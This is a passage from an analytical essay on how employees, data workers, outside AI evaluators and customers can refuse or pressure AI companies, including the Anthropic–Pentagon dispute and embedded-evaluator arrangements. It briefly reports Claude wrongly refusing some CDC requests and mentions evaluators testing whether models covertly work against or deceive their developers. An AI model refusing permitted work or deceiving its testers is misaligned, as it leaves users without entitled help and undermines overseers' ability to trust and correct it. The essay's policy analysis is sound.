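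Some employees stay because they expect someone worse to replace them. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, described this worry among his former colleagues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. It is a good reason to stay for someone who mainly finds faults that a less careful successor would miss, but a weaker one for a scarce researcher who makes models more capable. Her departure would slow the company down if it struggled to replace her, and if it could replace her easily, she would give up less influence by leaving.

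Others plan to stay so they can sound the alarm at a critical moment. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons to doubt that this would work. Companies will probably show their most sensitive information only to senior staff, a person can raise such an alarm only once, and the evidence has to be clear enough to persuade outsiders.

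Departures can also weaken opposition inside a company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company in 2021. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman two years later, more than nine in ten employees took his side. We can't know what the founders would have done had they stayed, but a company will look more united as its critics leave.

Staff have more influence if they stay for now and say in advance what would make them leave. If every worried researcher left, nobody inside would object, but if they all stayed whatever happened, executives could safely ignore them, as the government in Clark and colleagues' model ignores citizens who will never leave. Carlsmith set a condition of this kind when he wrote that he would see losing his ability to write publicly as a strong reason to leave Anthropic. The condition has to be specific, or he could always persuade himself that the company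 had not quite met it.

Benton chose an option between the two by joining METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. He thought companies would not restrain themselves unless outsiders could see what they were doing. At METR he could help outsiders check Anthropic's claims, though he could no longer object in the company's meetings.

### Staff whom a company can replace

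Most employees are not elite researchers and have little power on their own. In November 2023 this hardly mattered, because Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Even the most junior engineer had somewhere to go if the company collapsed, and so shared in the group's power.

Employees have much less power when they act alone. They may never see the most sensitive evidence, and their departure rarely delays a release. AI may weaken them further. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. A company that needs fewer people to write code depends less on each engineer, though it may depend more on the few who decide what to build. Coxon reached a very large audience after only four months at Anthropic, but he had to give up his job to do it, and few resignations attract such attention.

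Employees can make up for some of this by refusing together. In the earlier invented example, delaying a release would cost the company $500,000. If replacing a junior engineer costs $60,000, at least nine would have to refuse before replacing them cost more than the delay. Each must trust the other eight, and a manager who hears of the plan early could dismiss two of them and release on time.

A senior colleague could help junior engineers by making their objection her own, for example by saying she won't approve the test until everyone on the team can decline without penalty. The company would then have to consider losing her too, and the junior engineers would no longer have to speak first.

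## Contractors, data workers and outside evaluators

Most contractors know nobody at the provider who could take up their objections, as a senior employee can for a junior colleague. A rater who scores a chatbot's answers may have a contract with a staffing agency that supplies workers to an outsourcing firm, which sells the ratings to the provider. If she objects to a task, her complaint has to pass through both companies, each of which wants to keep its customer, and the people who designed the task may never hear of it.

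These intermediaries also make punishment hard to identify. A provider can order fewer ratings, and the outsourcing firm then ends some contracts because there is less work. When contracts are short, a firm can often get rid of a critic by letting the contract expire. Many people can learn to rate answers fairly quickly, so losing one rater has almost no effect on the provider. Confidentiality terms that bar workers from describing their projects also make it hard for them to compare conditions or warn the public.

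### Labeling text for OpenAI in Kenya

In late 2021, OpenAI signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Nairobi. About three dozen of them read and labeled descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could train a system to detect such text. TIME revealed the work in January 2023 and reported that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11% to 16% of that rate. Sama answered that the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits and the pay of team leaders.

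The four workers TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that Sama's counseling was inadequate. OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty. That option resembles a research subject's right to withdraw, but OpenAI relied on Sama to honor it. Workers who opted out could lose money even without a penalty, because they received a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material.

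Sama itself did refuse, ending all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. OpenAI had asked it to collect sexual and violent images, and some of those it collected were illegal in the United States. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. The workers had not chosen to end the work, but most were moved to projects that paid less, and some lost their jobs. One told TIME that the workers had explained to Sama that this was how they provided for their families.

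In May 2023, more than 150 content moderators and data workers voted in Nairobi to form a union. That July, four people who had worked on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate. The project had ended more than a year earlier, so they could publicize their treatment but had no work left to withhold.

### Google's raters and GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, supplies people who rate and rewrite the answers of Google's AI products. Raters could at first skip questions outside their expertise. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic had told raters that Google no longer allowed this. They now had to rate whatever part of an answer they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. Someone with no medical training might have to rate an answer about a rare disease. Google replied that raters also assess style and format,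 and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

Skipping a question is about the smallest refusal a worker can make. In this case it also protected users by keeping some uninformed ratings out of the results.

The raters also complained about short time limits, insecure jobs and unequal pay. According to a WIRED investigation from September 2025, GlobalLogic paid its own specialist raters $28 to $32 an hour, while people doing the same work through agencies earned $18 to $22. Some raters organized with the Alphabet Workers Union, and their group grew from 18 members in December 2024 to 60 in February 2025.

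That August, GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 raters in at least two rounds. One rater said the only reason he was given was a "ramp-down" of the project. Two workers alleged that GlobalLogic had dismissed them for speaking up, in complaints to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organize. GlobalLogic declined to comment to WIRED. Google said the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions.

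It is unclear how much the organizing contributed to the dismissals. WIRED also saw documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system that would rate answers automatically. The group had only 60 members six months earlier, so many of the 200 people dismissed had probably never joined. The two complainants could still be right about their own cases, because an employer can easily use a mass dismissal to remove a critic.

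An earlier group of Google's raters, employed through another supplier, Appen, campaigned for better pay and won raises in early 2023. A year later, Google announced that it was ending its contract with Appen, and said it wanted its supplier arrangements to be efficient. Workers who win concessions from a supplier can lose them when the AI company changes suppliers.

xAI employed many of its data workers directly, so they could refuse the company itself rather than an intermediary, but they were still easy to replace. In 2025, according to Business Insider, xAI asked them to record their faces to help train its model Grok, and some declined because they worried about how it would use their likenesses. That September, xAI dismissed about 500 data workers, roughly a third of the team, saying that it wanted more specialists and fewer generalists.

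### How contractors lost protection in California

An earlier version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protected contractors who report dangers, but lawmakers removed that protection before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the late amendments, lists the removal among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Another dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

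The omission matters because AI companies often give safety work to contractors. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* cites red-teaming and safety evaluations as examples. California's general whistleblower law also covers only employees.

Suppose two red-teamers, one an employee and one a contractor, discover that a company has misled the public about whether its model can help build biological weapons. Both report it to the state's attorney general. SB 53 prohibits the company from punishing the employee but not from declining to renew the contractor's agreement. The contractor might argue in court that she is really an employee. LawAI thinks this argument could work for people who serve one company full-time on long contracts, but many of those who most need protection don't work that way.

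According to LawAI, SB 53 does not protect organizations that evaluate models either if a company retaliates against them for reporting a danger or taking part in a government investigation. Yet the law requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. This encourages the public to take evaluators' work into account, while the law leaves evaluators open to retaliation if that work displeases the company.

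### What evaluators depend on

METR, the nonprofit that Benton joined after leaving Anthropic, seems far better placed than a data worker to refuse a company. It has scarce expertise and is funded by donations, and it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that the nonprofit accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and the tokens (units of model use) needed to run them. METR has worked with several competing companies and sometimes tests released models without their developers' involvement.

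But only Anthropic can show METR how Anthropic supervises its unreleased models. An evaluator can replace one donor with another, but it can get a company's confidential information only from that company. In Emerson's terms, this makes METR dependent on Anthropic, however much money METR has.

An evaluator that writes a critical report could therefore lose access without any open retaliation. The company might approve fewer requests next time or choose an organization that causes less trouble. The evaluator would struggle to prove why it lost access, much like an employee whom colleagues have quietly labeled a troublemaker.

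### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work on these terms. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

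METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows most clearly how a redaction differs from a veto. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe what was missing.

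Readers could therefore learn what METR believed but not check most of its strongest reasons. This is still better than a report whose gaps nobody can see. METR's rights also allowed it to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So at least one evaluator has declined to endorse part of a company's public claims and kept its access long enough to publish the disagreement. But the disagreement was moderate, so it is little evidence of how Anthropic would react if an evaluator found that it should stop training a model.

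### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, Altman also promised evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyzes models' internal workings. Their access was narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* said that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

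| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, by Anthropic's commitment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved researchers | A handful of models and selected safety evaluations |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Narrow categories of information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
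| What the evaluator can tell readers | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI also reviews the Transluce staff who will take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable concerns, but the screening gives the company some influence over who examines it. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure periods, which can delay publication.

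The rules about conversations may matter more than the redactions. OpenAI approves certain employees to speak with Apollo. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. An engineer with a private concern therefore cannot raise it with them in confidence, and dismissals over alleged sharing of information with an outside evaluator give OpenAI's staff another reason to be careful. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also criticized the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

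Even what Apollo learns from an approved employee may not reach the public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo explaining that it can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak with employees it has not yet approved. The pilots go well beyond testing a finished model shortly before release, and I think evaluators were right to accept them. But the promise of deeper access already gives OpenAI leverage over evaluators. Transluce expects to begin a more complete assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final. Transluce will therefore be writing up the pilot around the time it needs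 OpenAI's agreement on the next stage.

### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

Under Anthropic's demanding standard of independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part by refusing payment. Transluce also accepts no payment from OpenAI; OpenAI covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace.

The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is harder to reconcile with the standard. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, so it depends on Anthropic as a customer too. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but did not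 yet exist.

Accenture's size offers some protection, because the firm could easily survive losing the contract. If Anthropic paid it the full $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the managers and evaluators who work on the contract might lose their positions, and they are the ones who would have to write an unfavorable report.

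A company can still send away an evaluator that refuses its payment. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove supervisors just because it dislikes their findings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also questioned METR's independence, quoting its acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties could make criticism uncomfortable even if access were guaranteed.

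Gyges is right about authority, but expelling METR would still hurt a provider's reputation. Anthropic has publicly promised access, and breaking that promise soon after a critical report would look like an admission. In Schelling's terms, the company has staked its reputation on the promise. That stake constrains a company less if it can reinterpret what it promised. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's pilots fall short of Altman's pledge and noted that its announcement did not mention the pledge. OpenAI can also let the pilots expire, rather than expel its assessors, and offer worse terms, or none, for the next ones.

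### Whether an evaluator can refuse to endorse a result

An evaluator that controls its own conclusions can decline to call a model safe. This differs from an engineer's refusal to approve a test, because the company may not need the evaluator's approval to proceed. METR's disagreement about the early-warning threshold informed the public, but Anthropic did not have to act on it.

Limits on publication can also hide a refusal. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's released models behave well but that an internal-only model deceives its testers. Under the pilot's terms, Transluce could publish the first finding but not the second, though it could tell readers that the restrictions had affected its conclusions. It would send the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

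Evaluators can also refuse to take part on poor terms. A well-known evaluator's refusal is a real threat because the company wants that evaluator's name on the assessment. Goodfire showed that it could turn down a large offer when it declined to be bought by OpenAI, which had considered paying more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. But each evaluator knows that others might accept terms it rejects. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has. Seven weeks later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that Apollo had accepted less access, but treated the right to publicly explain the limits on its access as essential.

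That right is worth insisting on because a company that has restricted nothing important loses little by granting it. Evaluators would be more likely to keep it and get wider access if they agreed on minimum terms and all refused work that didn't meet them. Transluce already plans to document its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would let outsiders compare agreements. If enough respected evaluators made such a standard a condition of taking part, a company that rejected it would have to rely on evaluators whose approval was less persuasive.

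## Whether customers can refuse a provider they rely on

Customers can threaten to stop paying a provider. A large customer also has lawyers and a purchasing department, and it doesn't risk losing a visa or being seen as difficult when it refuses, as a worker might. But by the time it finds a reason to refuse, it may have built its daily work around the provider's model.

### How dependence builds up

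How hard it is to change models depends on the task. Many businesses reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. Changing providers may then take only a few new settings, as the trade publication VKTR points out. Gateways, which can send each request to any of several models, make it easier still. Changing models is nearly that simple for a task like summarizing emails. For more demanding tasks, the customer must find out whether the new model does the job as well as the old one, which takes far more work than changing the settings.

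Prompts, the written instructions that a customer gives a model, make it harder to leave a provider. Staff may revise them for months until one model follows them reliably, and another model may respond differently to the same words. Some customers also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. If they leave, they can take the examples but usually not the trained model, which stays on the provider's servers.

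Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to move to another provider because small differences in accuracy add up over many steps. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to process an invoice, and any mistake spoils the result. If the present model gets each step right 99% of the time, it processes 82% of invoices correctly. A replacement that gets each step right 97% of the time would process only 54% correctly. A test of single steps would show little difference between the two models.

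The provider may also hold files and logs that the agent relies on. Customers who buy a model through their cloud company often get a discount for committing to spend a certain amount there, and their security staff have already approved that cloud. If the cloud also sells rival models, this arrangement makes it easier to change models but harder to change clouds.

People can also forget how to do the work themselves. When the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2026, some went back to querying large datasets with Microsoft Excel, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). That was slow, but they still knew how to do it. An employer that no longer hires or trains people to do a task without AI loses this fallback, and may not notice until it needs it.

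### How many customers use several providers

Most large companies already use more than one provider. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) of 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of chief information officers in that survey used three or more families of models, up from 68% a year earlier. Okta, which sells login software, found in its usage data for June 2026 that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform.

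These figures overstate how many customers could leave, because the 81% includes models that a company is only testing. In a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 63% of the companies tested or used Anthropic's models, but only 44% used them in production.

A company can use three models and still depend on each of them. In a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers for the software company Dataiku, 81% expected to rely on two or more providers in 2026, and 93% said that different models were better for different uses. If a bank uses one model to write code and another to answer customers, losing either leaves it without a tested model for that job. Dataiku sells tools for managing several models, so it has an interest in showing that companies expect to use several providers, but the finding that models suit different uses makes switching look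 harder.

There is much less evidence about how hard it is to switch providers. The best evidence comes from companies that had to remove Claude from their defense work in 2026. Some of them said they would need at least six months to do so.

### An insurer decides whether to refuse

The following figures are invented. An insurer uses a model to process 10,000 claims a month, and the model wrongly rejects 1% of them. The provider announces that in two months it will replace this version with a faster one. In the insurer's tests, the new version wrongly rejects 3% of claims, which would mean 200 more mistakes a month. Each mistake costs the insurer $1,000 in appeals and compensation, so accepting the new version would cost it an extra $200,000 a month.

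The insurer has no tested alternative. Building and testing one would take eight months and cost $1 million, and the alternative would wrongly reject 1.5% of claims. If the insurer refuses the new version, its staff will have to process claims by hand for the six months between the old version's retirement and the switch to the alternative, at an extra cost of $900,000 a month.

| Choice | Cost in the first year after the retirement |
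|---|---|
| Accept the new version | $2.4 million |
| Refuse it and process claims by hand until a replacement is ready | $6.7 million |
| Accept it for now and build a replacement | $2.5 million |
| Switch to a replacement that is already tested | $0.8 million |

Without an alternative, the insurer accepts, because refusing would cost nearly three times as much. If it plans ahead, it also starts building a replacement, which costs slightly more in the first year and saves $1.8 million each year after that. The provider sees that the insurer complained and stayed, and may not learn for months that the insurer is leaving.

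If the insurer had built the replacement earlier, it could switch before the old version disappeared, for $200,000 plus the cost of the replacement's additional mistakes, so it would refuse the demand. But keeping the replacement ready costs $300,000 a year, which is worth paying only if the insurer expects a demand this bad more than about once in five years. This helps explain why sensible companies remain dependent.

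Even then, the provider might not give in. If it makes $1.5 million a year from the insurer and would have to spend $4 million a year to keep the old version available, it will let the insurer go. Three such customers acting together could change its mind. The insurer's refusal protects only its own policyholders, because other companies' customers still get the riskier version.

The calculation also leaves out people who never appeal. If half of those wrongly rejected give up, the new version costs the insurer only half as much, so accepting it looks better even though the policyholders are worse off.

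### What a provider can do alone

A customer with no alternative can do little if its provider proposes new terms at renewal, retires a model or cuts off access.

In June 2025, the coding company Windsurf said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all the capacity it bought directly for several Claude models. Windsurf had to find capacity through other suppliers and restrict what its free users could do. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic's reason was understandable, but Windsurf had not broken any rule, and its users were not involved in the dispute.

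Customer protests have sometimes led a company to restore a retired model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again six months later, in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Businesses that used GPT-4o through the API kept access both times.

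Notice helps only if it is long enough. Anthropic's policy has promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. That is plenty for a company that uses the model to summarize emails, but much too short for the insurer.

Providers also decide what a model will refuse to do. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested that anyone had intended the refusals, but the CDC could not have fixed them alone.

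A customer is safer from sudden changes if the model runs on systems the provider cannot access. The California district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down the versions of Claude deployed on Pentagon systems, or see what users typed. But the Pentagon wanted better versions as they came out, and only Anthropic could train them.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

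US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not been written for AI surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

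Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic's refusal was credible because the company had, in Schelling's terms, staked its reputation on it. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that abandoning the restrictions would contradict its founding purpose, and Amodei had published his views on both subjects. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which made the refusal less threatening to the Pentagon and easier for Anthropic to carry out.

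Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. But the company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. Anthropic made this estimate itself while asking a judge for help. Even so, it shows why the US government is an unusual customer: it can also tell other customers to leave.

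By Wertheimer's test, a customer does not coerce a provider by switching to another, because no provider has a right to a customer's next contract. The California district court similarly accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. Pressing unrelated companies to drop Anthropic was different, because it threatened business that the Pentagon had no right to take away.

The government needed Anthropic's models even while it was punishing the company, but not enough to accept the two restrictions. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift their usual guardrails for the Pentagon's unclassified work, which gave it less need to give way. But Claude was the first model on its classified networks, and an official conceded that the military would struggle to replace it quickly.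 On March 4, a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei draft terms and writing that the two sides were "very close". By April, government agencies were also reportedly beginning to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Hegseth allowed six months for the change. A March 6 memo then gave the department 180 days, until September 2, to remove Anthropic's products. Exemptions were possible only in rare cases where a unit could show it had no viable alternative.

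Removing Claude first required finding where it was used. The software company Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its system for intelligence analysis and targeting, because the system relied on prompts and workflows made with Claude's coding tool. A contractor told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that certifying a replacement for military use could take 12 to 18 months. Developers also expected to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

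Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement. Others obeyed an order they thought wasteful because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this."

On September 10, just after the deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini on the Pentagon's internal AI portal in August, bringing the number of models there to three (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On October 5, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de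 IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

Replacement therefore took about seven months, a little longer than Hegseth had allowed but much less than the contractor had feared. Most customers would probably find it harder to replace a similarly complex system, because the Pentagon could order its staff to cooperate and had three other leading providers eager to help.

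How well the replacements work is less clear. Michael said the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT. Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael had pushed for the change and Palantir had carried it out, so neither was likely to call it a failure. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. But the official mainly blamed the Pentagon's portal, which did not let users build agents, so this is weak evidence about the models themselves.

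### Contractors caught in the dispute

Other companies had to choose sides in a dispute they had not started. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to the military.

In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations supporting Anthropic described the difficulty of replacing Claude in defense work. The Pentagon had 180 days to comply, but contractors said officials wanted them to start within days or weeks. They had to find everywhere their defense work involved Claude, including the tools they used to write and test software. Some had found no adequate substitute for certain tasks, and some replacements would take at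 least six months.

The associations represent companies that were losing money, so they had reason to emphasize the losses. Part of the cost also came from the ban itself. A company that chooses to stop using Claude can keep the code Claude has written, because that code still runs without it. The contractors were unsure whether they could keep theirs, and often could not tell which lines Claude had helped to write.

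A contractor could keep using Claude by giving up its Pentagon work, but few would do that for a tool. So contractors' decisions to stop using Claude are poor evidence that they agreed with the Pentagon about the risk.

### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
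| March 26 | Federal district court in California | A procurement law from 2010 | Blocked the designation and the wider bans while the case continued |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | A supply chain security law from 2018 | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| August 27 | District court in California | The 2010 law and the Constitution | Found the measures unlawful and set the designation aside |
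| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | The 2018 law and the Constitution | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |

The California judge concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Their relationship had been good for two years under the same restrictions, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. The ruling changed little in practice because the designation under the 2018 law remained. A week later Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

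The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic meant well but thought its motives were irrelevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the court thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old versions. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

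This reasoning could apply to almost any provider, because every provider trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, another provider's agreement to "all lawful uses" will be weak evidence that it thinks those uses are safe.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought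 the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### European rules on leaving and stopping

Few customers have the Pentagon's power, but EU law gives ordinary customers some help with leaving a provider. The EU Data Act's switching rules, which have applied since September 12, 2025, cover cloud and similar online services, probably including most hosted AI models. Providers can require no more than two months' notice. They must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if they can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. They must let customers take their data, and until January 12, 2027 they can charge only what the switch costs them. After that they can't charge for switching, though they can still impose a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

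These rights would let the insurer retrieve its claims records promptly and for free, but it would still need eight months to build and test a replacement. It might also have to leave a fine-tuned model behind, because the Act lets providers withhold their trade secrets.

The EU AI Act goes further and can require a customer to stop using a system. An organization that uses a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants or decides which emergency patients to treat first, must monitor how it works. If the organization has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator. This duty was to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for systems like the examples above, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical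 devices.

A legal duty can make a refusal more credible. A provider can try to negotiate with a hospital that would simply rather not use a particular version, but there is nothing to negotiate if the hospital says the law prohibits it from continuing.

But the duty is much less useful if the hospital has no fallback. Suppose the hospital discovers that its system gives some heart attack patients too low a priority. If its nurses no longer know how to sort patients themselves, suspending the system could delay treatment for everyone, and the hospital might reasonably fear that obeying the law would kill more people than breaking it. Because the duty also depends on what the hospital has reason to believe, a hospital that cannot safely stop using the system has a motive not to look very hard for problems.

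Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to have and test exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. I think regulators should require the same of anyone who uses a high-risk AI system, because an organization that has practiced stopping will find it easier to admit when it should stop.

### Whether staff can decline a system their employer has adopted

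The AI Act mainly addresses whether an employee who distrusts a system can reject one of its answers, rather than whether they can stop using it altogether. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation. The employer must give those people the training and authority to do so. These duties fall under the same postponement. They do not give every employee a right to avoid the system.

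Formal authority to override a model may not be enough to let someone refuse its decisions. If a claims handler has to review 120 of a model's decisions in an eight-hour day, she has four minutes for each. If a careful review takes 12 minutes, she can do only 40, and she must approve the other 80 largely on trust. Her employer has not prohibited her from overriding the model, but she will miss her target if she reviews every decision carefully.

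Managers can also require people to use AI. One US official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. This rule is fairly mild because staff can still ignore the output. Such a requirement becomes more serious if people have to justify ignoring the model but not following it. A nurse who makes a mistake by following the system can then blame the software, but she is personally responsible if she makes the same mistake by overriding it.

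The Pentagon staff who put off replacing Claude refused in another way, by complying slowly. This protected them for a while because nobody could easily tell reluctance from a difficult technical job. But it could only delay the change, and managers who saw only the delay could not learn what their staff thought was wrong with the change. An employer that wants to know when a system is failing would do better to count how often staff override it, ask them why, and set targets that leave time for checking.

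## What the law protects

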